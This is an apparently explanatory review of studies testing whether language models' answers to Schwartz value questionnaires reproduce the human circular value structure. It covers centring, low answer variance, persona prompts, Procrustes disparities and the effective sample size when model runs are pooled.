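Researchers can isolate the variation within models by subtracting each model's average score for a value from its score in each run. Averaging each model's runs into a single row leaves mainly the differences between models. Without one of these steps, pooling also makes the sample look larger than it is. If four models each complete 300 runs, the data have 1,200 rows, but the differences between models are still estimated from only four averages. The chat logs that Koo and colleagues analysed raise the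 same issue, because each person contributed many conversations.

### When the answers barely vary

A correlation is the covariance of two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it is undefined when one of the scores never changes, as happened with Gemma 2 27B. When a score barely changes, noise largely determines the correlation.

If respondents' real priorities have variance s² for each value and independent noise adds variance n², the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by s²/(s² + n²). If the true correlation is −0.6, s² is 0.5 and n² is 0.1, the observed correlation is −0.5. If s² falls to 0.02 and nothing else changes, the observed correlation is only −0.1. A weak correlation may therefore mean that the two values are unrelated or that the respondents hardly differ.

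Centring can make the problem harder to see. Suppose a model answers 5 for nine of the ten values in every run, while its score for power alternates between 1 and 3. Its average answer is then 4.6 in some runs and 4.8 in others, so centring shifts the nine constant scores together by 0.2. They correlate at +1 with each other and at −1 with power. Power therefore appears to oppose universalism and benevolence, as Schwartz predicts, even though only the power score changed.

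GPT-4 may have come close to this in Rozen and colleagues' experiment. When it answered under 300 different names at temperature 0.7, six of the 19 values had the same centred average, 0.65 to two decimal places. These were both kinds of self-direction, both kinds of benevolence, and the concern and tolerance kinds of universalism, which all lie on the same side of the circle. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 gave almost all the items for these values the same answer under almost every name. Centring would then push the correlations among the six values towards +1.

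Studies that report correlations should therefore also report standard deviations, ideally both before and after centring. In the Swiss and British survey samples that Oeschger and colleagues analysed, the centred scores for the ten values had standard deviations between 0.58 and 1.05 on a six-point scale. If a model's scores vary by a tenth of that, its failure to match human correlations is weak evidence of how its values relate to each other.

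Plisiecki and colleagues removed items that every model answered identically. This makes the correlations possible to calculate, and it is reasonable when the aim is to find out how models differ. In a test of the circle, though, the same step could remove the values on which all models agree and leave gaps in it.

### The circle between people and within one person

Psychologists face the same question about what the correlations run over. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues explain in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (2024) that researchers have usually studied the circle across people. But Schwartz's explanation concerns conflicts that each person faces when acting, so it implies some structure within individuals as well.

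Correlations across people can differ from correlations within one person over time. Skimina (2020), in *Personality traits and value preferences at different levels of their hierarchical structure*, found that people who generally care more about their family and friends do not practise religion more often than others. But a given person attaches more importance to caring for family and friends while practising religion than at other times, perhaps because people pray for those they love.

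*Testing the Circular Structure and Importance Hierarchy of Value States* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2018) examines changes from one moment to the next, using reports on 13,873 everyday acts from 374 people. For a week, participants' phones prompted them seven times a day to report what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and how important various values were in that activity. These importance ratings, called value states, formed the circle only for freely chosen acts.

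Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, compared four structures by examining value traits and value states both between and within persons. Value traits are a person's general priorities, as the PVQ-RR measures them. The three overlapping samples had 449, 293 and 218 adults, who took part at three points five to seven weeks apart. All four structures were stable over time but only partly matched the circle. Skimina and colleagues argue that value states within a person come closest to what the theory is about, which makes the usual evidence from differences between people somewhat indirect.

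Researchers can also look for the circle in a single set of answers from each person. A method called unfolding places people and values on the same map, with each person's point nearest to the values that person rates highest. If the values form a circle, someone who prizes stimulation should also rate hedonism and self-direction fairly highly, and give lower ratings to values farther around the circle. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) describes an earlier unfolding analysis of five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. In every sample, the values lay on a circle, with the people scattered inside it. A good unfolding map implies a circle in the correlations across people, but that circle can appear without a good unfolding map.

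Oeschger and colleagues repeated this analysis with the Swiss and British survey data and found all ten values in their expected places. Stress-1 was 0.185, compared with an average of 0.26 for scrambled data. This comparison matters because unfolding can produce meaningless circles. The method first converts ratings into distances by subtracting them from a constant. Borg and Bardi warn that a very large constant makes all the distances nearly equal, which places everyone near the centre of a ring of values and brings Stress-1 close to 0 whatever the answers were.

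Changes in people's values over months also follow the circle, though less exactly. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 to 811 students at schools in Germany and neighbouring countries at the start and end of a school year. Values that are neighbours on the circle tended to change in the same direction, and opposites in different directions. Only two pairs of neighbours were in the wrong order (achievement and power, and benevolence and universalism). The pattern was weaker among 119 British university students over three months, and changes in stimulation and hedonism, which are neighbours, correlated at −0.26. Each participant contributed one change score per value, so these correlations also run across people. They show that people who change in one value tend to change in related ones, but not that any one person's values fluctuate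 around the circle.

### Whether a model that fails the test lacks coherent values

When models answered the questionnaire with no persona, their answers either hardly varied or were inconsistent for the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that language models "cannot be treated as 'individuals'" with coherent priorities. Part of this argument depends on comparing repeated runs of one model with a population of people, but one person answering repeatedly might do no better than the model.

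Suppose one person fills in the PVQ-RR 300 times in an afternoon. Bardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's value scores correlated at about 0.90 with their scores a month later. If a value has a standard deviation of 0.8 across people, that correlation implies a standard deviation of about 0.25 across one person's repeated answers, which is less than the effect of moving one of the value's three items by one step on the scale. Real changes of priority would be even rarer within an afternoon than over a month, so most of the variation would come from slips, boredom and second thoughts about the wording. There is no reason for slips to follow Schwartz's circle. Someone with completely firm values and perfect concentration would give 300 identical answer sheets, and correlations can't be computed without variation.

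People's value states vary in a structured way, but they vary because situations change, and a bare questionnaire presents the same situation every time. A closer counterpart to this variation would be the values that one language model expresses across many different tasks, especially tasks where it can choose between courses of action.

The comparison with a person is inexact because each run of a model starts afresh, whereas a person remembers earlier answers. Finding the circle in the repeated-sampling design is therefore more informative than not finding it. If the circle appears across repeated runs of one prompt containing all the items, a chance difference early in the questionnaire must have shifted later answers in a consistent direction. If it does not appear, the model might have no coherent priorities, or it might have priorities so firm that its answers differ between runs only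 by noise.

Inconsistent answers to items for the same value are a stronger sign of incoherence, because they appear within a single completed questionnaire and so can't be explained by a lack of variation between runs. If a model answers 6, 1 and 6 to the three items for tolerance, the average of 4.3 does not describe a stable priority.

The usual reliability coefficient also fails to measure this inconsistency when one model answers repeatedly, because it depends on variation between respondents. A model that answers 5, 5 and 5 in nearly every run, with an occasional random 4, has a reliability close to zero despite being almost perfectly consistent. A better measure is the spread of the three answers for the same value within each questionnaire, which researchers can compare with the spread in human answers and with the spread of answers to three items for different values. The human comparison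 matters because items for the same value differ in content, and people do not answer them identically either.

Rozen and colleagues' conclusion is therefore well supported only for models that gave contradictory answers about the same value. If a model's answers barely varied, the circle would be missing even if its priorities were firm and coherent.

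## The same models with and without personas

Rozen and colleagues gave six models the same questionnaire with and without a persona, and compared each set of answers with the same human map. Their experiment covers both the repeated-sampling and persona-population designs, changing only the prompt between them. They posted the study in 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

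### Five prompts for one questionnaire

Each prompt contained all 57 items of the PVQ-RR, and the model replied with 57 numbers. Rozen and colleagues ran each of the five prompts 300 times at temperature 0 and 300 times at 0.7, so each model was due to complete 3,000 questionnaires. The prompts differed in what they told the model about the person answering.

| Prompt | Information about the respondent |
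|---|---|
| Basic | none |
| Names | a title and surname, such as Ms. Garcia, with 60 of the 300 names from each of five ethnic groups |
| Demographics | a random age from 18 to 75, gender, field of work and hobby |
| Generated persona | a description of two or three sentences that the model had written earlier |
| Value anchor | a phrase expressing one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" |

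The models were GPT-4 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Gemma 2 from Google, and two sizes of Llama 3.1 from Meta. All date from 2023 or 2024. The full names of the Gemma and Llama models include their size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

### Fit to the human map

The table shows the Procrustes disparity between each model's map of the 19 values and the map for Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups. A disparity of 0 means the maps are identical, and 1 is the worst score. The first figure in each cell is for temperature 0 and the second is for temperature 0.7.

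| Model | Basic | Names | Demographics | Generated persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
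| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.19 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.17 |
| Range | 0.42–0.92 | 0.12–0.71 | 0.15–0.75 | 0.22–0.58 | 0.10–0.23 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

For comparison, suppose the values formed separate clumps instead of a circle, with all the values in a clump at the same point. Two clumps, one for each half of the circle, would have a disparity of about 0.60 from an evenly spaced ring. Three equal clumps would have a disparity of about 0.32, and four, one for each quarter, about 0.19.

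With the basic prompt, every model's map was further from the human map than three clumps of points are from the ring. GPT-4's disparity at temperature 0 was 0.92, the same as the average for 19 randomly placed points. With value anchoring, every model's map matched the human map about as well as four clumps match the ring, or better. The other three prompts roughly halved the average disparity compared with the basic prompt, but their results ranged from a good match to a worse match than two clumps give.

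Rozen and colleagues give no margins of error. Changing the temperature moved Gemini 1.0 Pro's result for demographics from 0.42 to 0.75, so small differences between prompts probably mean little. The gap between the basic prompt and value anchoring is much more reliable, since it appears in every model at both temperatures.

### Why the basic prompt fails

Rozen and colleagues blame low variation and inconsistent answers to questions about the same value. They don't publish standard deviations or the spread of answers to those questions, so it is unclear which problem affected which model.

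Low variation was clearly the problem for Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0, where the cell is empty because some scores never changed. The other empty cell is there because the model's replies to the demographic prompt were not in a usable format. Gemma 2 9B had a disparity of 0.42 at temperature 0, the best result for any basic prompt, but 0.82 at temperature 0.7. Because its score nearly doubled when only the randomness of the answers changed, the score is poor evidence about the model's priorities.

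GPT-4's average answers were also odd. It ranked conformity to rules first and benevolence-caring 18th, whereas people rank them 16th and first. Rozen and colleagues suggest that answers given without context probably reflect artefacts of the training data. GPT-4 may instead have answered as a chatbot, which has rules to follow and no family or friends to look after. If so, its ranking might be a sensible self-description, and the human ranking would be the wrong standard for judging it.

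The October 2024 version and the published paper report the same disparities, but the interpretation changed. The remark that models cannot be treated as individuals with coherent priorities appears only in the earlier version. The published paper limits its claim to answers given without context, which fits the evidence better.

The paper also does not say whether the correlations use centred scores, as it mentions centring only for the ranking of values. Gemma 2 27B's empty cell suggests that they do not, because subtracting a fluctuating average from a constant score would normally make that score vary. If the scores are uncentred, a low disparity does not guarantee that opposing values correlate negatively.

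### One item at a time

In an appendix, Rozen and colleagues gave the two Llama models the 57 items in sequence instead of all at once, to test whether this made a difference. They used every prompt except the basic one. Value anchoring still gave the lowest disparity, at 0.18 for the 8B model and 0.14 for the 70B model.

They report no significant difference between the two formats, but they tested only the ranking of values. Some disparities changed considerably. For Llama 3.1 70B, the disparity for generated personas fell from about 0.4 to 0.20, while the one for names at temperature 0.7 rose from 0.44 to 0.69. In the sequential format, both models have exactly the same disparity at the two temperatures for three of the four prompts, which may be a copying error. The appendix therefore supports the result for value anchoring but leaves open how much the format matters for other personas.

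### Matching the ranking but not the correlations

Models did much better on value ranking. Rozen and colleagues ranked the values by their average centred scores and correlated this order with the human one. The correlation exceeded 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, and was between 0.75 and 0.85 with value anchoring. The main exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, which had a very low correlation. The human benchmark itself correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from the European Social Survey's representative samples, so many models' rankings matched the benchmark about as well as another set of human data did.

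A model could rank the values well but still produce a poor map of how they relate. The next table compares two models that were given names as personas. The rank correlations are calculated from the average scores published by Rozen and colleagues.

| Model | Temperature | Rank correlation with humans | Disparity from human map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
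| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

At temperature 0, the two models matched the human ranking equally well, but Gemini's map matched the human map less well than a map of two clumps did, while Gemma's did nearly as well as a map of four. Raising the temperature made Gemini's ranking a worse match, with benevolence-caring falling from third place to 13th and humility rising from ninth to second, but brought its map somewhat closer to the human one. For Gemma, no value's average changed by more than 0.05, but the disparity between its map and the human one almost halved.

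The ranking is easier to match because it requires only general knowledge of what most people find important. The circle also requires knowledge of how people's priorities differ.

A rank correlation also does not measure how far apart the values' scores are. GPT-4 prompted with names at temperature 0.7 gave power-dominance a centred average of −2.81, twice as far below zero as the human average of −1.40, yet power-dominance ranked 19th in both sets of data.

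### Names, demographic details and model size

The demographic prompt contains more information than a name, but on average it did no better. For GPT-4 it did much worse, with disparities of 0.53 and 0.74, compared with 0.32 and 0.28 for names. Across all the models, it did better than names in seven of the 11 comparisons, including all four for the Llama models, and worse in the other four. It is unclear why an age, gender, occupation and hobby add so little to what a surname provides.

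One possible explanation is that the demographic details make personas differ in too few ways. The circle has two axes, and a population has to vary along both to reproduce it. If a model relied mainly on age, making every older persona more conservative and every younger one more open to change, the values would split into two clusters, with a disparity near 0.60 regardless of the size of the age effect. The other details may add little variation, since the fields of work are as broad as "clerical work" and the hobbies include shopping and preparing a hot drink.

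Some evidence suggests that a single label can affect answers too strongly. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), models answered the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 as personas defined by characteristics such as gender, education or political leaning. Their value scores mostly shifted in the same direction as the differences between real groups, but the shifts were three to three and a half times as large. Among real people, those characteristics explain only a small part of the differences in values. If they explain most of the differences among simulated persons, the correlations will mainly reflect how the model portrays demographic groups. However, the study did not test whether this affects the circle, and Llama 3.1 70B and both Gemma models did well with demographic personas.

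Names may also prompt fewer stereotypes. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared names with explicit labels such as "a Hispanic woman" in five open models. Names led to less stereotyped self-descriptions and brought answers to 100 American survey questions closer to those of the corresponding groups. The names and labels in that study conveyed the same race and gender, whereas the names in Rozen and colleagues' experiment suggest an ethnic group that is not in the demographic prompt. Their two prompts therefore differ in content as well as form.

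A cleaner test would give the PVQ-RR to personas with the same attributes, conveyed to the model in different ways. To study how models adapt to users, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) conveys the same attributes through names, explicit statements or past conversations. It uses a name as a cue for an attribute only if at least 90% of the people with that name in North Carolina's voter records have the attribute. Choosing names this way would make it easier to tell what information a surname adds.

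Model size does not explain the differences either. Gemma 2 9B, one of the two smallest models, had a disparity of 0.12 with names at temperature 0.7, lower than GPT-4's 0.22 with value anchoring. Both Gemma models did well with names and demographics, but Llama 3.1 8B did poorly with both and was consistently worse than the 70B version. Lutz and colleagues likewise found that a 7B model simulated demographic groups better than a 70B model. Yehudai and colleagues found no consistent effect of size among seven value-anchored models. Training methods are a more likely cause than size, but Rozen and colleagues' experiment does not show which aspect of training matters.

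Gemma's good results could also be due to its answers varying more between personas. If names changed Gemma's answers a lot and GPT-4's hardly at all, Gemma would produce a clearer map even if both models represented human values equally well.

### Ranking 140 statements without a persona

A questionnaire lets a respondent rate everything as important. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) prevented this with a Q-sort, in which respondents sort statements into columns of fixed size. The study used 140 moral statements, such as "Rules should apply equally to everyone, regardless of their social status," and nine columns, scored from −4 to +4. The two end columns held eight statements each and the middle one held 28. Every respondent's scores therefore have the same average and spread, which makes centring unnecessary.

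Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements, and so did 12 models from the GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The models had no persona. Each model ranked all 140 statements, and a fixed rule converted the ranking into columns. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, which gave 240 model sorts.

Zheng and colleagues then gave each statement a position in a three-dimensional space. For humans, they looked for groups of people with similar sorts and found three typical viewpoints. A statement's coordinates are its scores in those viewpoints. For a model, the coordinates come from the three main ways its ten runs differed. They rotated one space to fit the other, then correlated the two sets of coordinates. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, so higher is better, unlike with disparity. As a second measure, they correlated the distances between all pairs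 of statements.

Agreement was low on both measures. Correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.37 for the rotated coordinates and from −0.04 to 0.18 for the distances. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest coordinate correlations, both 0.37 at temperature 0. The newer GPT-5.2 reached only 0.19, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.07. Because the rotation always produces some agreement, even random coordinates would score around 0.1.

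This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The human positions reflect differences between people, while the model positions reflect differences between runs of the same model, which may be due to chance alone.

The published figures support this reading. Zheng and colleagues report each model's stability, which is the average correlation between its ten sorts. More stable models tended to agree less with the human reference. The rank correlation between stability and agreement was −0.75 across the nine models with a result at temperature 0, and −0.67 across ten models at temperature 0.7. The agreement score therefore seems to depend partly on how much a model's answers vary.

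If a model's ten runs differ in fewer than three independent ways, Zheng and colleagues call the result degenerate and report no agreement score. This happened in five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature: both smaller Qwen3 models at both temperatures, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at temperature 0. They warn that a missing score means neither high nor low agreement. However, nearly identical runs can still receive a score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sorts at temperature 0 correlated at 0.997 with each other, so its score is based on very small differences. Requiring a minimum amount of variation would be better.

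For every model, including the degenerate cases, Zheng and colleagues compared the average ranking with each of the three human viewpoints and kept the best correlation. The median of these best correlations was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, far below the rank correlations in Rozen and colleagues' study. One reason may be that almost all 140 statements express something most people approve of, so few are as easy to rank against each other as benevolence and power. Wording also had a large effect. When Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, although these averages came from only three runs per wording.

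The human reference also has problems. In the most common viewpoint, which 22 of the 35 participants define, the eight lowest-ranked statements include "Protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society." The instructions reserved the lowest column for the most harmful principles. Some participants may have misunderstood the task or grown tired of sorting 140 statements. The three viewpoints barely changed when Zheng and colleagues left out one participant at a time, but that check would not detect a misunderstanding that many participants shared.

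The study also doesn't test Schwartz's circle. Zheng and colleagues assigned each statement to one of the 19 values, but 42 of the 140 belong to universalism-concern and only two to power-dominance. Stimulation, humility and power-resources have none. With so few statements about power and excitement, the sorts show little about the conflicts that define the circle.

### What is untested on newer models

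The models in Rozen and colleagues' table are far behind those of late 2026, and newer research repeats only parts of the experiment. Yehudai and colleagues tested more recent open models, including Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, but built their simulated populations from value-anchored answers. In one version, 53% of the population consisted of answers given without a persona, to represent people with no dominant value. They do not report the value structure of those answers separately, and they did not test names or demographic details.

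Some newer models still give answers that vary little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 106 models questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey, and converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the least varied national group of people. Models also differed widely from one another, with the study's measure of dispersion at 0.080 for GPT-4.1 and 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the basic prompt were repeated, some current models' answers might therefore vary too little to test whether the values form a circle, while others' would vary enough.

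## Different models as respondents

Repeated runs of one model may vary too little to show any value structure, but different models often disagree strongly. Studies that treat each model as a respondent use this disagreement to look for the circle. They have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tested few models and partly because they measured values differently.

### Four chatbots and 40 questionnaires

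For *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave the PVQ-RR to Google's Bard, Anthropic's Claude 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in August 2023. Each chatbot completed all 57 items ten times at its default settings, each time in a separate browser tab. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues then pooled the 40 answer sheets and tested them as if they came from 40 respondents.

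The prompt told the chatbots that their creators had designed them to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement matched that style rather than asking about the chatbots' own priorities. The answers may therefore reflect what a chatbot had learned about its developer's intentions. Ten more runs per chatbot with a slightly reworded prompt gave very similar answers.

Reliability was high, ranging from 0.74 for tradition to 0.97 for stimulation. Nine of the ten values scored at least 0.87, compared with an average of 0.77 for people who answer the PVQ-RR. The coefficient rises when respondents differ widely, which makes these figures less impressive. If one chatbot answers 5 to every item about hedonism and another answers 2, the hedonism items correlate strongly across the pooled rows, even if each chatbot's small variations from run to run are random.

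Hadar-Shoval and colleagues also ran a separate confirmatory factor analysis for each value. They accepted a model if its chi-square was less than five times its degrees of freedom and its CFI and Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) were both above 0.90. The TLI is similar to the CFI but penalizes complexity more. The models for conformity, security, tradition and self-direction met all three conditions. The model for power failed on TLI (0.845), and the model for universalism failed on both CFI (0.869) and TLI (0.803). The model for benevolence did not converge, meaning the software found no stable solution. Achievement, hedonism and stimulation have only three items each, and a one-factor model always reproduces three correlations exactly, so their models could not fail.

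Only four of the ten values therefore passed a test that they could have failed. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as mostly acceptable and conclude that the data have construct validity, meaning that the scores measure what they are supposed to. They left out RMSEA because it depends on sample size. The standard formula gives an RMSEA between 0.14 and 0.26 for the six values with a testable model, far above the usual limit of 0.08, although small samples tend to inflate it. Even a good fit would not test the circle, because each model covers only one value.

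### The correlations by circular distance

The published correlation table allows a test of the circle. The second column below gives the average correlation at each circular distance, calculated here from that table, and the third gives the lowest and highest.

| Circular distance | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | +0.12 | −0.47 to +0.78 |
| 2 | −0.09 | −0.55 to +0.62 |
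| 3 | −0.13 | −0.54 to +0.35 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.61 to +0.28 |
| 5 (opposites) | −0.35 | −0.59 to +0.26 |

The averages give the theory some support. Neighbours have the highest average, opposites have the lowest, and four of the five opposite pairs correlate negatively. But the averages do not decline across distances 2, 3 and 4, where they are all close to −0.11, the value that centring produces from random answers. In the human chat logs, by contrast, Koo and colleagues found a decline at every step, from +0.26 for neighbours to −0.17 for opposites, after adjusting for people's overall rating levels.

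By a normal approximation, only two or three of every hundred possible orders of the ten values around the circle would produce a decline as steep as Schwartz's order does. The pattern is therefore probably not due to chance, but it depends on a few pairs of values.

Four pairs of neighbouring values correlate positively, as the theory predicts: stimulation and hedonism (+0.78), hedonism and achievement (+0.75), conformity and tradition (+0.62), and benevolence and universalism (+0.45). The other six neighbouring pairs average −0.23, which is lower than the average for values four steps apart. Three of the six directly contradict the theory: self-direction and stimulation (−0.47), security and conformity (−0.46), and tradition and benevolence (−0.41). In each of the first two pairs, both values belong to the same higher-order value. Self-direction and stimulation, for example, are both supposed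 to express openness to change, but chatbots that scored high on independent thought tended to score low on novelty and excitement.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues read the same table as agreeing with Schwartz's model. They list six strong negative correlations as evidence, but only two are between opposites (hedonism and tradition, and security and self-direction). Another is between benevolence and conformity, which are just two steps apart on the circle and should, if anything, correlate positively. Such a list can look convincing because nearly any two values can be described as conflicting. Averaging all 45 correlations by distance prevents this kind of selection.

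### Why 40 rows count as about four cases

The correlations are also much less certain than would be expected from a sample of 40. A pooled correlation combines the variation within each chatbot's runs with the differences between the chatbots' averages, and those differences are large in these data. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues used discriminant analysis to find the weighted combinations of values that best separate the four chatbots. The statistics they report imply that differences between chatbots make up 92% of the variance in the best combination and 76% in the second best.

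A standard formula from survey research converts this overlap into an effective sample size. If N rows come in groups of m, and a share ρ of the variance lies between the groups, then

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The 40 rows come in groups of ten. If the share of variance between groups is 0.92, they are equivalent to 4.3 independent cases, and if it is 0.76, to 5.1. The share for a single value is probably lower, because discriminant analysis picks the combinations of values that differ most between groups. But even at a share of 0.5, the 40 rows are equivalent to only about seven independent cases.

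With 40 independent respondents, any correlation stronger than about 0.31 is statistically significant at the 5% level. With seven respondents the threshold is 0.75, and with four it is 0.95. Only the correlation between stimulation and hedonism passes the threshold for seven, and none passes the threshold for four. Treating many outputs from one model as independent participants makes the results look more precise than they are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists this as a common error.

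With so few chatbots, a round map is also almost no evidence for Schwartz's circle. The two best combinations account for more than 99% of the separation between the four chatbots, so their average profiles lie almost in a plane. The values would therefore fall close to a circle in some order, as they must with three respondents. In these data, the order differs from Schwartz's in several places.

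### Why one dominant dimension gives a line

Using many more models solves the problem of sample size, but another problem remains if the models differ mainly in one respect. On an ideal circle, the correlation between two values at angles a and b is

cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b.

The first product comes from one axis of the circle and the second from the axis at right angles to it. If models differ along the first axis only, the second product disappears and the correlation is cos a cos b. Each value's position then depends only on its loading on that axis, so the values lie along a line.

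If the axis runs from self-direction to its opposite, security, then stimulation and universalism, the values on either side of self-direction, both load at 0.81. Hedonism and benevolence both load at 0.31, achievement and tradition at −0.31, and power and conformity at −0.81. A single axis cannot distinguish the two values in any of these pairs. Hedonism and benevolence are four steps apart and should correlate at −0.81 on an ideal circle, but on the single axis they correlate at +0.10.

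Averaging the correlations by circular distance does not reveal this problem. With one axis and otherwise random scores, the averages are +0.40, +0.15, −0.15, −0.40 and −0.50, half those of the ideal circle. They still fall steadily from neighbouring values to opposite ones, because each average mixes pairs that fit the theory with pairs that do not. The spread of correlations at each distance is as important as the average for this reason.

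The four chatbots seem to have differed largely along one such line. The first principal component of their published correlations, the single dimension that captures the most variation, accounts for about 40% of the variance in the ten values. It runs from hedonism, stimulation, achievement and, more weakly, security at one end to conformity, tradition and self-direction at the other. This line is not an axis of Schwartz's circle, since it separates self-direction from stimulation and puts it beside tradition. It could instead reflect how lively each chatbot described its personality as being.

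Plisiecki and colleagues also found a dominant dimension in their much larger sample of 50 models. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. The 47.1% would not rule out a circle by itself, because ten values evenly spaced on a perfect circle have two components of exactly 50% each. A circle differs from a line in having a second component about as large as the first.

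Most of the 45 questionnaires behind these percentages are unrelated to Schwartz's theory, but one measured his values with 30 statements that models rated from 1 to 5. Plisiecki and colleagues sent each statement in a separate request and analysed the 35 models that gave a usable answer to all of them. The models' answers about values do not reduce to one dimension. They produced three factors, the first of which accounted for 20.2% of the variation, whereas a questionnaire about anxiety symptoms had a single factor that accounted for 59.9%.

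A circle would also produce three factors in uncentred answers, one for the general tendency to agree and two for the axes, but so would three unrelated clusters of values. Plisiecki and colleagues did not examine the order of the values, and 35 models are too few for a precise analysis of 30 statements, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the circle.

Plisiecki and colleagues provide evidence that a general response tendency affects models' answers about values. They compared a neutral prompt with one that told models to answer as a typical human. Under the neutral prompt, the variance between models was about 16 times as large for "I seek out pleasure in life" and 13 times as large for "I value my creativity and individuality". These ratios were among the 20 largest across more than 1,300 items. Models' answers to such statements apparently differ mainly because some models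 attribute pleasures and personal qualities to themselves and others do not. That tendency would make hedonism and self-direction scores rise and fall together across models.

Training can also push models' answers towards one dimension by making the models agree with anything socially desirable. Lin calls it factorial collapse when models give nearly the highest rating to every desirable item and the remaining differences form one general factor instead of several distinct traits. Centring would not fully remove this factor, because agreeing with desirable statements would raise scores for benevolence and universalism more than for power.

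Random variation also makes differences between models harder to see. Plisiecki and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 and normally collected one answer per item. Three items happened to appear twice in identical prompts, and the two answers matched in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.55. Averaging several answers to each item would show stable differences between models more clearly.

### Scoring free text instead of ratings

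*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of measuring the values of 17 models. One used standard questionnaires, including the PVQ-40. Another rephrased questionnaire items as requests for advice, so the models did not have to answer on a rating scale. For example, "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights" became a question about whether the user should believe it. A separate model then rated how far each reply leaned towards yes.

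In the third method, models answered open questions, many of them dilemmas, such as whether to follow one's own vision for a project or conform to the team's plan. GPT-3.5 Turbo broke each reply into short statements. A version of Llama 3 8B trained for the task then judged which values each statement supported or opposed. The answering model's score for a value was the average of these judgements. Each answering model contributed one row of data, so the correlations reflect only differences between models.

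With both questionnaire methods, nearly all the correlations between Schwartz's values were positive, even those between opposites. Ye and colleagues attribute this to some models giving higher ratings overall. Centring should correct for that, but the centred correlations still did not match the theory. With free text, Ye and colleagues report that neighbouring values correlated positively and distant values negatively. Lin's review describes the free-text results as largely reproducing Schwartz's circle.

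The individual scores are more mixed. For 12 of the 17 models (GPT-4 Turbo and those from the InternLM, Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen families), the average correlations between values 1 to 5 steps apart on the circle, calculated here from the published free-text scores, are +0.24, +0.14, 0.00, −0.01 and −0.07. The correlations fall with distance, as predicted, but opposite values barely conflict on average. Power and universalism, which are opposites, correlate at −0.69 as predicted, but hedonism and tradition, also opposites, correlate at +0.81. Benevolence and universalism are neighbours but correlate at −0.54. The other five models could change these averages.

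Model size may explain some of the anomalies. The two smallest Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters, have the two highest scores among the 12 models for each of power, tradition and hedonism. Very small models write less coherent replies, which may express fewer of the reservations that larger models express about these values. Scores for achievement and benevolence also hardly vary, ranging from 0.87 to 0.97 and from 0.92 to 1.00 on a scale from −1 to 1, so their correlations with other values depend on tiny differences.

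Ye and colleagues also compared four pairs of similar values from different theories, such as hedonism and indulgence, which should correlate positively. The average correlation was 0.57 with free text, 0.21 with standard questionnaires and −0.01 with requests for advice. This suggests that the free-text scores are more coherent, but the coherence may not come from the models being measured.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the scoring model helps to produce the circular pattern, because it learned during training how values relate to each other. The method also allows one statement to count towards several values. A sentence that praises trying something new on one's own terms can raise the scores for both stimulation and self-direction. Neighbouring values would then correlate partly because they share evidence. Assigning each statement to only one value, or scoring different values from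 different replies, would remove this overlap.

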